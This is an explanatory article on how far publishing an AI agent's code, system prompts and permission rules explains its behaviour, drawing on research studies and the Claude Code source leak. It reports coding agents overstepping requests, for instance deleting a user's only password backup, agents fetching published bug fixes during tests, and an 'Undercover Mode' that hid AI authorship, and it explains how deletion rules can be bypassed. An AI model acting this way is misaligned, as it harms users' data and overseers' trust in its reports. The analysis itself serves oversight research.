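# Algorithmic transparency for AI agents: what showing users the code, system prompts and control algorithms reveals

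## What it means for an agent to show how it is built

Algorithmic transparency is the practice of letting people see how an automated system works. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Making an agent transparent means showing its users the source code, the developer's standing instructions to the model and, depending on the agent, the rules that rank its search results or the program that moves a robot's limbs. Users can then see how information travels through the agent and what the surrounding software allows. They may still be unable to work out why the agent deleted a particular file, because knowing an agent's design is different from knowing what happened in a single run.

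### One request, one step

When a user types "tidy this folder" into an agent on a laptop, the agent's *model* proposes what to do. The model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each way the text might continue. The function depends on its *weights*, numbers that training sets beforehand and that the user's request doesn't change. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and Kimi K2 has a trillion, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026).

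A model cannot open a folder by itself. The rest of the agent is called the *harness*: the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the tools, the code that assembles the model's input, and the permission settings. Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) defines an agent as model + harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and compares the source code of eleven agents, whose harnesses range from about 100 lines of code to about a million. A programmer can read even a million lines of code in a way that nobody can read a trillion model weights.

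*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each stage of a step in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own machine and has an open-source harness. Given a request to tidy a folder, the harness would first assemble the *context*, which is all the text and data the model receives. The *system prompt*, meaning the developer's standing instructions, and the tool descriptions go near the top. One tool, for instance, is named "shell" and takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. Codex then adds a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, another note that names the current directory, and finally the user's request.

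Software then converts the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and samples the model by drawing new tokens at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. The result may be a message to the user, but at this early stage it is more likely to be a *tool call*, a structured request for the harness to do something, such as running the command that lists a folder's contents. The harness applies its *permission check*, which allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. If the call passes, the harness runs the command, appends the listing to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it, such as "I sorted your files into four folders." Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before then. The harness carries out every operation on the disk,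 since the model only produces text.

### The same step in symbols

Three expressions cover all of this:

c = B(system prompt, tool descriptions, history)

y ∼ p(y | c, weights)

a = G(y)

B is the part of the harness that builds the context c. The history consists of the user's messages, earlier outputs, tool results and retrieved files from the run so far. The middle line describes the model. Given c and the weights, it assigns a probability to every possible output y, and the software draws one of them. G is the part of the harness that turns the output into an action a, and it includes the permission check, the user's settings and the stopping rule.

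Other papers divide agents in nearly the same way. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness as three procedures: one builds the context, one executes the model's response and updates the state, and one decides when to stop. It defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, separates a "context manager" from an "action interface" that maps model outputs to operations. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) covers the middle line by defining a model as a learned function from context to output.

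*Algorithmic disclosure* means showing how an agent works by design. It gives a reader B, G and the standing text, which consists of the system prompt and the tool descriptions. It does not show what the weights mean, what happened in any particular run or how the random draw came out.

Suppose that after listing the folder, the model gives probability 0.70 to a command that sorts files by type, 0.25 to one that sorts them by date, and 0.05 to one that deletes duplicates. A reader of B knows what standing text influenced those probabilities. A reader of G knows what the harness will do with each of the three outputs, including whether a permission check will block the deletion until the user agrees. But the code doesn't contain the 0.05, so it can't show that about five in a hundred users with the same folder and request would see the agent propose a deletion. The uncertainty grows over a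 long run because each output changes the context for the next. If the model takes its most likely option with probability 0.9 at each of twenty steps, it will do so at every step in only about 12% of runs.

Disclosing an agent's harness lets users read a part of the system that has a fair amount of influence on its performance. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs in all. The choice of harness, together with how well particular harnesses suited particular models, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. No harness was best across all models and tasks, and the effect of a piece of harness code on an agent's results depends partly on which model it runs with. Because the study measured only scores on medical tasks, it doesn't show how well someone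 who read the harness could predict a single action.

Even an open-source harness may not contain the whole of B. In Codex, the public repository shows B only up to the point where the request leaves the user's machine. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server then turns the request into the final prompt and controls the content of the system message. The tool list and the other instructions come from the user's side. When a conversation grows too long, Codex requests a shorter replacement from the server, which includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read.

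### The definition in ADEPTS

*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of openness for agents. The framework, from FAIR, an AI research laboratory at Meta, lists six capabilities that an agent should offer its users. One is transparency, which has three tiers. At the algorithmic tier, the agent can "passively show how, by construction, information flows into its architecture", including its models' system prompts and any other technical aspect, for example by showing its own code. At the verbalized tier, it can explain the reasons for its actions in words or code. At the mechanistic tier, it can show its reasoning as derived from inspecting its internal components, such as the neural network. D'Oro and colleagues illustrate each tier with four types of agent.

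| Agent | Algorithmic | Verbalized | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Source code and system prompts | Why it preferred one app to another | How layers and nodes of the network contributed to an output |
| Coding | Algorithms and libraries it uses to analyse code | Why it suggests a certain rewrite, and the likely benefit | How its model identifies patterns and anomalies in a codebase |
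| Search | Search algorithms and ranking criteria | Which keywords and context led it to certain articles | How features and weights influence the final ranking |
| Humanoid robot | Control algorithms and sensor data | How it assessed obstacles when choosing a path | Which neurons respond to shapes and colours, and how that leads to handling an object |

Two expressions in the definition matter most. "Passively" means that the agent does nothing new to be transparent. The code and the prompt exist before anyone asks a question, and they are the same whether the agent has just tidied a folder or damaged it. Hohensinner and colleagues make a similar distinction for models. They treat interpretability as a passive property (how far a human can directly understand the internals) and explainability as an active process that produces reasons. An explanation given on request is another output from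 p, with the same chance of error as any other. A published file can be out of date or incomplete, but its accuracy does not depend on how well a model describes itself.

Something is known "by construction" if it follows from how the developer built the agent, without observing the agent's behavior. If the code stops the loop after fifty tool calls, no run can make more than fifty, whatever the model's weights or the user's input. Observing runs could not establish this limit as firmly, because the next run might exceed it.

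Some of the examples claim more than the definition supports. D'Oro and colleagues write that access to a computer-use agent's code and prompts lets users see how it processes data and makes decisions. Users can see how it processes data, but most of the decision-making happens in p, which is in neither the code nor the prompt. Similarly, a list of libraries explains a coding agent's suggestion only if the libraries produced it, and in modern coding agents the model usually did. The claim holds up better for a search engine with a written ranking formula or a robot with a written control law, because the disclosed text determines what the system chooses. The robot's sensor data, however, is part of a particular run rather than the design. ADEPTS is a conceptual paper and reports no measurements, so it offers no evidence on how much users would understand.

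### Are the tiers a ladder?

D'Oro and colleagues call the tiers of each capability progressive, meaning that an agent reaches a tier only if it also does well on every tier below it. They order the transparency tiers by how hard each is to implement and how deep the information goes. Under this scheme, an agent that explains its actions should already have shown its code.

Some agents show users more of their reasoning than of their code, and others do the opposite. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents, and the project's website, AI Agent Index, counts 23 of them as fully closed source at the product level. One of these is OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, but the website's *ChatGPT Agent* entry also lists a visible chain of thought, the running text in which a model works through a task, and a trace of all the agent's actions. Codex has a public harness, but the server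 returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form with a readable summary.

The tiers in ADEPTS make more sense as separate kinds of information, any of which a developer can supply without the others. Some products with a visible chain of thought may well fall short of the verbalized tier, since the example D'Oro and colleagues give is a *faithful* chain of thought, one that reflects the reasoning behind the action. But publishing the harness would not make the chain of thought any more or less faithful, so this requirement doesn't show that the tiers must be reached in order. If "progressive" is only a rule for awarding grades and doesn't predict what products will do, ChatGPT Agent gets no transparency grade even though it displays all its activity, and the grade is no longer informative.

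The three tiers also leave out a plain log of inputs and past actions, even though D'Oro and colleagues derive the transparency capability from the principle that an agent should expose both, along with its reasoning and plans. Such a log doesn't describe a design, offer a rationale or involve inspecting a network. It is a *run record* of what the agent received, produced and did in one run, and it may be the most useful item for many users.

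### From credit files to prompts

The demand for algorithmic transparency predates both AI agents and the term itself. In *Scalable Approaches to Transparency and Accountability in Decisionmaking Algorithms*, a speech by a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, Brill (2015) traces it to public unease about the files that credit bureaus kept in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1970 Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gave consumers the right to see, dispute and correct the information in their credit reports and required companies to notify them when a report led to an adverse decision. Those rights concern the input data and the resulting decision. Later the industry began to reduce each report to a single credit score, and people asked what went into the score and whether it disadvantaged certain groups. Congress ordered a study of the scores' use in car insurance. The commission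 spent four years on it and found that the scores did not serve as a proxy for race or sex in that setting. Brill thought the data and the outputs can matter more to consumers than the algorithms themselves.

The phrase "algorithmic transparency" was in use a little before Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska, who are commonly credited with it, published their study of algorithms in journalism online in 2016. Katherine Noyes used it in a headline about the Federal Trade Commission that CIO's *Ashkan Soltani* page dates to 10 April 2015, and eWeek's *FTC Expands Its Technology Investigations Office to Protect Consumers* lists it among the topics of the commission's new technology office. Diakopoulos and Koliska contributed a definition that states what transparency is for. According to reading notes on jzhao.xyz, they define it as disclosure of information about algorithms "to enable monitoring,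 checking, criticism, or intervention by interested parties". On that reading, releasing code that nobody can check or act on provides little transparency.

In the Columbia Journalism Review, Diakopoulos sorted what a newsroom might disclose into four layers: the data, the model that processes it, the inferences with their errors and uncertainty, and the interface that presents the disclosure to readers. The article's main example was a BuzzFeed News investigation of match-fixing in tennis, which searched for players whose matches showed unusually large swings in the betting odds. BuzzFeed published a popular article, a detailed methodology and the annotated source code. It withheld the players' names, but Stanford students soon recovered all 15 by collecting the original data again and matching it against the anonymised version.

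For a system of that kind, a reader who has the code and the data can repeat the calculation and see which swings put a given player on the list. The code and data together explain both the general method and the particular result. A language-model agent's code is not enough to explain a particular result, because it leaves the decisive step to the model's weights and a random draw.

### How it works, and why it did this

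The jzhao.xyz notes also summarise a 2018 paper by Rader, Cotter and Cho that distinguishes "how" explanations, which describe the way a system produces its recommendations, from "why" explanations, which justify the system and its outcomes without revealing the mechanism. Algorithmic disclosure is a "how" explanation. But when users of an agent ask "why", they want to know what caused one event, which is narrower than a justification of the system.

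Suppose the agent, while tidying, moved a tax return into a subfolder named "Old". The published system prompt instructs the model to group files by the date they were last changed, and the code shows that the listing tool returns names and dates. Together they describe quite well how the agent sorts folders, but they don't show whether the listing in this run had the right date, or whether the user had written an hour earlier about clearing out last year's papers. The run record would settle both points. Only repeated runs would show how often the model makes this move with the same context. Why the model favoured "Old" over a folder called "Taxes" is a question about the weights. A *verbalized explanation* is the agent's own account of the choice, and a *mechanistic explanation* is an account that researchers draw from the model's internal computation.

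Users can still use the design to rule out some explanations for a single decision. Suppose the code shows that the model receives a file's contents only after it calls the file-reading tool, and the run record contains no such call. Then the figures inside the tax return played no part in the move, whatever reason the agent gives afterwards.

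## The program around the model: what reading an agent's source code settles

Reading a harness is largely a matter of knowing where to look, and Barbaste and colleagues found the same seven subsystems in all eleven coding agents they examined. Four of them appeared in the folder-tidying example. These are the *loop*, the *tools*, the *permissions* and the *model integration* code, which assembles the input and sends it to whichever company serves the model. *Memory and context* code chooses what to keep when the history exceeds the model's input limit. *Orchestration* code starts other agents, called sub-agents, and gives them parts of the job. *Extensions* let users and outside developers add tools, rules and instructions.

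The mini-SWE-agent harness, a research baseline from Princeton and Stanford, has a 100-line core, while Codex CLI has a million lines.

| Part | mini-SWE-agent | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Runs until an exit message or a limit on steps, cost, time or malformed replies | Runs tool calls in parallel and stops when the model ends its turn |
| Model integration | One call through a library that reaches over 100 models | OpenAI's own interface, with separate instructions for each model |
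| Tools | One, which runs any shell command | 25 to 30, including a special format for editing files |
| Memory and context | Keeps everything until the context is full | Summarises long histories; a background agent keeps notes from past sessions |
| Permissions | No approval step unless the user turns one on | Command rules, user scripts, a model that reviews requests, and operating-system isolation |
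| Orchestration | None | Sub-agents that inherit all or part of the conversation |
| Extensions | Programmers can swap in Python classes with matching methods | User scripts, plugins from a marketplace, outside tool servers |

The shorter program, mini-SWE-agent, is far easier to read, but a reader learns less from it about what the agent might do. An hour reading its core code is enough to establish that the model can run any shell command without anyone's approval. Codex's code takes much longer to read but lets the reader rule out far more actions. Still, much of a large harness has nothing to do with the agent's actions. About three-fifths of the code in OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, belongs to its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and its developer kit. Someone who only wants to know whether the agent can delete files can skip that code.

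### What a reader can learn from each part

Anyone planning to leave an agent running overnight need only read the code for its loop to learn what will stop it if the model doesn't. Google's Gemini CLI ends a session after 100 turns by default. Hermes, from Nous Research, has a limit of 90 rounds, not counting rounds spent executing code. Pi, a deliberately small agent, has no limit on turns or spending, so it runs until the model stops requesting tools.

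The model integration code shows which company receives the context and whether the same model answers every request. In Gemini CLI, a chain of rules and classifiers picks a model for each request, so two steps of one run can use different models. This part of a harness often contains prompt text as well.

Tool definitions need more careful reading because the list in the source may differ from the list the model receives. OpenCode gives models from OpenAI's GPT family a patch tool instead of the ordinary editing tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools but loads only a core set at first, and the model searches for the others when it needs them.

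An agent's memory code affects whether the model still sees an instruction given early in a long session. Seven of the eleven agents have a model summarise the history once it passes a threshold. Gemini CLI does this when the history fills half the model's input limit, and it keeps only the most recent 30% word for word. If the user wrote "don't touch the tax folder" at the start, that instruction may be kept only if the summarising model includes it. Mistral Vibe, an agent from the French company Mistral, puts the user's earlier messages back alongside the summary. Readers can see this difference in the source code, but they can't tell from it how good a particular summary will be.

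Orchestration can change the effect of a permission setting. In Claude Code, a sub-agent working in the background cannot show the user an approval dialog, so requests that would normally trigger one are refused. Extensions can also change the effect of a setting. Mistral Vibe lets users install scripts that rewrite a tool call before the permission check. A reader who has studied the whole harness still needs to know which extensions are installed to fully understand the agent.

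### Which lines the model decides

Without error handling, a typical agent loop is a few lines long. The labels on the right show what determines the result of each line.

```
context = standing text + user's request          CODE
repeat:
  if steps, cost or time exceed a limit: stop     CODE
  output = model(context)                         MODEL
  if output has no tool call: show it and stop    MODEL
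  for each call in output:
    verdict = check(call, settings)               CODE, or the USER
    if verdict is "allow": result = run(call)     CODE
    else: result = "refused"                      CODE
    add call and result to context                CODE
```

The model controls only two lines, but they determine which commands reach the permission check and when the work is finished. By default, mini-SWE-agent has no such check and sends every command straight to the shell. In Hermes, the harness has some control over when the work ends. If the run has changed code files and the agent has not tested them since, the harness responds to the model's final answer by starting another round of work.

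The notation from the first section makes the division exact. For any output y that requests an action,

P(the action runs) = p(y | c, weights) × g(y)

where g(y) is 1 if the permission check allows the action, 0 if it blocks it, and the probability that the user agrees if it asks. The source code gives g, apart from the user's answer, but not p. If g is 0, the product is 0 whatever the model does, and a reader can be certain that the action won't run. If g is 1, the action runs exactly as often as the model proposes it, and the reader knows only that it is possible. Code therefore fixes which actions are possible, blocked or subject to approval, but it seldom fixes which of the permitted actions an agent will take.

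### The same rule in code and in words

Suppose a developer wants the folder-tidying agent never to delete anything. In Codex the developer could add a rule to the permission check:

```
prefix_rule(pattern = ["rm"], decision = "forbidden")
```

The command `rm` removes files, and the rule sets g to 0 for every command that begins with it. The developer could instead write "Never delete files" in the system prompt. That sentence changes the context and, through it, the other factor in the product, p. If the model would otherwise propose a deletion in 5 runs out of 100, the rule stops all five. The sentence might stop all five or only three, and nobody can work out which from its wording.

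The rule also applies only to commands that match its pattern. A model can delete files with the `find` command or a few lines of Python, and neither begins with `rm`. Some harnesses try to close such gaps by analysing commands more thoroughly. OpenCode parses each shell command into its grammatical parts. Hermes undoes common quoting tricks before comparing a command with 47 dangerous patterns, and it blocks twelve more patterns even when the user has switched approvals off. Codex adds a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. On Linux, the sandbox makes everything outside the approved folders read-only, as well as the project's version history inside them, so any command that tries to delete these files fails. A user who wants to know whether an agent can destroy something will usually learn more from the sandbox settings than from the list of forbidden commands.

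Researchers make the same choice when they need certainty. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested coding agents on bugs whose fixes were already public. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the agents' network access to everything except the model.

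Reading the source code can also reveal that the program doesn't enforce a rule that the prompt presents as enforced. OpenCode gives the model a description of its editing tool that includes the sentence "This tool will error if you attempt an edit without reading the file". Barbaste and colleagues looked for code that tracks which files the model has read and found none. The sentence may still make the model read files first, but a user who saw only the prompt would have thought the program enforced this.

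The permission check can also rely on a model. When Codex needs an approval, it can pass the planned action to a separate model session called Guardian, which compares it with a written policy and returns a verdict. OpenHands, another open-source agent, has the model rate the risk of its own actions. In such harnesses, g is partly a model's output. Codex's code still shows that it refuses the action if Guardian times out or returns a malformed answer, but not what verdict Guardian will return on a particular command.

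### Workflows and agents

Source code reveals more about a system when it controls more of the sequence of steps. In Barbaste and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's engineering guidance defines a *workflow* as a system that follows predefined code paths and an *agent* as one in which the model directs the process.

A workflow for tidying a folder might list the files, ask the model to label each one "documents", "pictures", "receipts" or "other", reject any other answer, and move the file to the folder with that name. With ten files there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible results. The model chooses the labels, so a reader can't predict which result will occur. But the reader can establish, without knowing anything about the model, that every result leaves ten intact files in those four folders. An agent with a shell tool could produce the same result, but it could also rename, compress or delete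 the files, and its source code contains no list of outcomes to check.

Fixed sequences can handle serious work. Agentless, an earlier bug-fixing system, locates a fault, repairs it and then validates the repair, and its developers reported results competitive with agent loops on a standard set of tasks. Many products combine fixed sequences with agent loops. The coding agent Aider applies the model's edits, looks for errors and failed tests, and calls the model again with whatever it found, up to three times by default. The model writes the edits, but Aider's code controls whether the checks run. Gemini CLI has a planning mode in which the model can use only tools that read, until the user approves its plan. In that mode, readers can establish almost as much from the source code as they could for a fixed sequence.

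### What agents do when nothing stops them

If every action is permitted, g equals 1 everywhere and the agent's conduct depends on p alone. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents under nearly those conditions to measure how often the agents go beyond an ordinary, harmless request. In one scenario, the user asks for a quick clean-up of a folder with five files: two pieces of junk, two project files and an old backup that holds the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

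Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and if it either changes something or reads a sensitive location such as the user's command history. They wrote 101 seed scenarios and varied each one in five ways, altering the wording, the files, the distractions, the traps and how clearly the prompt marked the boundary. A trap is a condition a program can check afterwards, such as "the password backup is gone". A scenario entered the benchmark only if a scripted reckless agent set off more traps in it than a scripted cautious one. This test rejected none of the 505 candidates, but five were dropped as duplicates. They ran the remaining 500 on 15 pairings of four products with six models, for about 7,500 runs. They recorded shell commands and the agents' internal tool calls, compared the files before and after, and counted a run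 as overeager if at least one trap went off.

Three of the models ran in all four products, with these overeager rates:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands ranges from 0.2% to 4.5%, while the other three products range from 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands completed 74.8% of the tasks and the others between 69.9% and 73.5%, so its agents were not simply doing less.

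Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to permission policy and describe OpenHands as a framework that asks before continuing. This is hard to accept because they switched off interactive confirmation for the tests. Claude Code ran with a flag that skips permission checks, OpenHands with its confirmation mode off, and Codex with approvals set to "never" and full access to the machine. The paper names no particular setting for Gemini CLI. The OpenHands agents could still have stopped to ask a question in ordinary text, but no permission check required it. The products also differ in their system prompts, tools and time limits, and the study doesn't separate these effects. It does show that something in the harness other than an approval step can change an agent's behaviour a great deal.

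Someone who had read the source code of Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands would have correctly concluded that each agent can delete the password backup under these settings. The conclusion would have been the same for all three, even though the rates ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%.

The scoring is reasonably sound. Two people reviewed 50 runs, and the automatic judge caught every run they considered overeager. It also flagged six they did not. Those false alarms were concentrated in one type of scenario. That type makes up 15 of the 500 scenarios, so it can account for at most three percentage points of any rate in the table.

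In a second experiment, Qu and colleagues changed only the user's message. They wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a block headed "Scope of consent", which spelled out what the agent was authorised to do. Removing the block raised the rate of overeager runs from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of 76 runs) for Claude Code running GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The code, system prompt and permission settings were the same throughout, so disclosing the agent's design would not have revealed the difference.

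The size of this effect is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the MiniMax condition without the consent block, using a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the set of 500 scenarios, where many other features also varied, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of runs when the prompt gave no boundary and 11.8% when it stated one explicitly, a difference small enough to be chance. Qu and colleagues consider the 76 scenarios especially sensitive and treat the larger effect as an upper bound.

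### How much the harness changes results

Two studies tested whether a harness affects an agent's success as much as it can affect the agent's conduct. Both used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects, each with tests for checking whether a repair works.

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code. They connected each release to the same copy of the same model and ran it twice on 50 tasks. The success rate varied between 23% and 39%, with an early peak and no significant trend. Average tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

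Their title suggests that users who complain of a worse agent should suspect the harness. The evidence is strong for token use, which rose by 52% between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, released a day apart, while the success rate stayed at 26%. The researchers traced the rise to a rewrite of the search tools and a change in how the harness presents tool results to the model. Both changes had passed all the project's automated tests. A programmer reading the changes would have seen that the agent now searched differently, but could not have calculated the 52% increase.

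The evidence is weaker for success rates. Between two runs of the same release, 12.3% of task outcomes changed, although Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that the runs agree closely enough to rule out chance. At that rate, the success rates of 35 equally good releases would probably span about ten percentage points by chance alone. The observed range was sixteen points, so some releases may really differ, though by less than the raw differences in their success rates.

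Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, an identical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code (half a million lines of code) and mini-SWE-agent (100 lines at its core) differed by 0.2 points when averaged over four models.

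This is the better evidence on success rates, because it has the reruns, more tasks and several models. It also shows that the harness can still affect results. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. A reader could have found the likely cause in the code. When a response hits the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue and OpenCode does not. Thirty-four OpenCode trials ended that way, and all but one failed. But a reader couldn't have learned from the code that this model would hit the limit so often. With a DeepSeek model on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, but on the larger set the two harnesses were less than two points apart.

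Both studies found larger differences in cost than in success. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. The code shows part of this difference in advance. Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens at every step, against 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens of the three harnesses, because it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and its history grew with each one. The code determines the cost of each step's fixed text, but the number of steps depends largely on the model, so a reader can't tell from the code alone which harness will be cheaper to run.

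These results are compatible with the overeager rates. Task completion was nearly the same across Qu and colleagues' four products, but the highest rate of overeager behaviour was many times the lowest. When they repeated one pairing with three random seeds, the overeager rate stayed between 11.4% and 12.8%. Harnesses that fix about the same number of bugs can evidently differ in what else they do. On other kinds of task, the success rate may also depend more on the harness, as it did in Wang and colleagues' medical tests.

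### What readers found in Claude Code's source

Most people who read an agent's code read one whose developer publishes it, but on March 31, 2026, the unpublished source code of Anthropic's Claude Code became public. Anthropic had released version 2.1.88 with a 59.8-megabyte debugging file that pointed to an archive of the complete source, about 512,000 lines of TypeScript. Security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the leak, and within hours developers had copied the code across GitHub. Anthropic called it a packaging mistake caused by human error and said that it exposed no customer data or credentials, according to AI Central's newsletter article *Anthropic Goes Open Source*.

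Claude Code was much more than the polished interface to Anthropic's model that many developers had thought it was. Its source included a coordinator that splits a request among sub-agents, each with its own context and tool permissions, and a memory system that keeps a short index loaded and fetches details when needed. It also contained features that users had not been told about, and these affected different groups of people.

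AI Central describes a detector that uses fixed text patterns to scan the user's messages for profanity and other signs of frustration, then logs the result as usage data. No model is involved, so reading the code shows exactly what counts as frustration. Asking the agent would be less reliable, because the model may not receive any information about what the harness logs. Another mechanism inserts fake tool definitions when it detects that someone may be recording outputs to train a competing model. Anyone who tried to reconstruct the agent from recorded traffic might therefore have mistaken the fake tools for real ones.

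"Undercover Mode" was for Anthropic staff and switched on when they contributed to public software projects. It instructed the agent to leave out internal codenames, mentions of Claude Code and the usual credit to an AI co-author. Ordinary users would not have triggered it, but it could have affected people who read those projects without installing Claude Code. Because the mode worked through instructions, the source code shows what Anthropic asked the model to do, but not how reliably the model complied.

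A third group of features was not running. The code contained 44 *feature flags*, named switches that turn pieces of code on or off, and AI Central reports that about 20 of them controlled features that Anthropic had built but not released. These included KAIROS, which would let the agent keep working in the background, and autoDream, which would reorganise its memory while the user was away. Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained* describes both in the present tense, as things that Claude Code does. A user who read only that article could reasonably have believed that both features were already active on their laptop.

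To avoid this mistake, a reader has to find the condition that controls each feature and check whether it is true in the released product. Checking can be impossible from the code alone if the developer sets the condition from its own servers. Specialists make this mistake too. On a second audit, Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code's numerical limits on reply length applied only to Anthropic's internal builds, as did an instruction never to claim that tests had passed when they had failed. They also corrected errors about other agents in the April edition of their study. For instance, they had written that Mistral Vibe could apply an edit when the text to be replaced matched only approximately, but the matching code only produced suggestions for error messages.

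The leaked source also covers only one version of the product. Barbaste and colleagues still relied on it in July because they had nothing newer, and they warn that the version in use by then might differ. By September 18, Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* had reached version 2.1.277.

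## The system prompt and the other text the model reads

The user in the folder example typed three words. The rest of the model's first input came from the company that built the agent, the developers of its tools, the people who run the project it is working on, and the agent's own notes from earlier sessions. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the user's message is only a small part of what Claude receives. A company that publishes its "system prompt" may be disclosing only the first row of this table.

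| Text | Who writes it | When the model gets it | Covered by a published system prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's developer | At the start of every run | Yes, or at least its core |
| Feature rules, such as those for web search | The developer | At the start, if the feature is on | Not in Anthropic's case |
| Tool descriptions | The developer, or whoever supplies an outside tool | At the start, or when the model looks for a tool | Often not |
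| Project instruction file | The people who run the project | When the agent works on that project | No |
| Skills | The developer, users, outsiders or an agent | When a task calls for one | No |
| Memory | Usually the agent | In later sessions | No |
| Reminders | The developer | In the middle of a run | Only if the developer publishes the harness too |
| Sub-agent prompts | The developer, with the task added by the main agent | When the sub-agent starts | No |

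A *project instruction file* is stored with a project's files and holds advice for any agent that works there. Claude Code looks for one named CLAUDE.md. Santos, Costa and colleagues (2025) collected 328 of these files from 100 popular public projects for *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents*. Nearly three-quarters described how the software is organised, and a third listed commands for the agent to use. Someone who runs Claude Code on another team's project is therefore giving the model instructions that the other team wrote, though they can open the file and read them.

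A *skill* is a guide that the model opens when needed. Barbaste and colleagues found support for the same skill format in nine of the eleven harnesses they studied, and agents had written some of the skills. Anthropic has moved Claude Code's instructions for reviewing code into a skill, so a run without a review may never include them. Claude Code also automatically saves notes about users and their work, so two people with identical system prompts can get different contexts for the same request.

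The model receives some text in the middle of a run. Codex users can set a goal, and the agent then keeps working until it judges that it has met the goal or spent its token budget. According to Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, a series of notes by a programmer who follows these texts closely, the feature depends mainly on two prompt files that the harness inserts at the end of a turn.

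A single reminder can determine whether an agent succeeds. In *CODESCOUT*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search a project for the code behind a reported bug and must submit their answer through a special tool. GPT-5 scored 3 out of 100 for finding the right files, and 78 with an added reminder to submit an answer.

Sub-agents have their own contexts, which users seldom see. In a case reported on noperator.dev, a user asked Claude's research feature about the causes of the First World War and saw stray text about Hebrew calligraphy lessons in Sydney. Anthropic explained that a display fault was showing a sub-agent's context: a full system prompt, tool definitions, the user's saved preferences and search data. The calligraphy query was one of the examples Anthropic had written into the prompt. The company said the examples were "not meant to be confidential", but the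 user saw them only because of the fault.

### How much of the context is standing text

By Liu and Han's count, the standing text takes up 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, which is open source, and 16,600 in Claude Code. Suppose that the user's request adds 50 tokens and that each step adds 500 more in commands and results. If neither harness shortens the history, the contexts grow like this:

| Step | mini-SWE-agent context | Standing text | Claude Code context | Standing text |
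|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 tokens | 94% | 16,650 tokens | over 99% |
| 20 | 10,350 tokens | 8% | 26,150 tokens | 63% |
| 100 | 50,350 tokens | 2% | 66,150 tokens | 25% |

Someone who has the standing text knows nearly everything the model is reading at the first step. By the hundredth step of a mini-SWE-agent run, that text is 2% of what the model is reading, and the rest is in the run record. A small share can still have a large influence, as the CODESCOUT reminder did, so the percentages measure only how much text a reader is missing.

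### What companies publish

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's website and phone apps, along with past versions. It started in August 2024, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Copes read 29 versions for *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts* and found that they had grown from a very short text to thousands of words. The company still updates them. For example, its page for Claude Opus 5 mentions Claude Fable 5.2, a later model.

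The published set doesn't include prompts for the company's agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an omission Willison (2026) regrets in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. It also leaves out the tool descriptions for the chat apps. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) got a list of 23 tools from Claude, including tools for running commands, searching past conversations and fetching web pages. This is a large gap for an agent, because the tool descriptions set out what the model can have the harness do.

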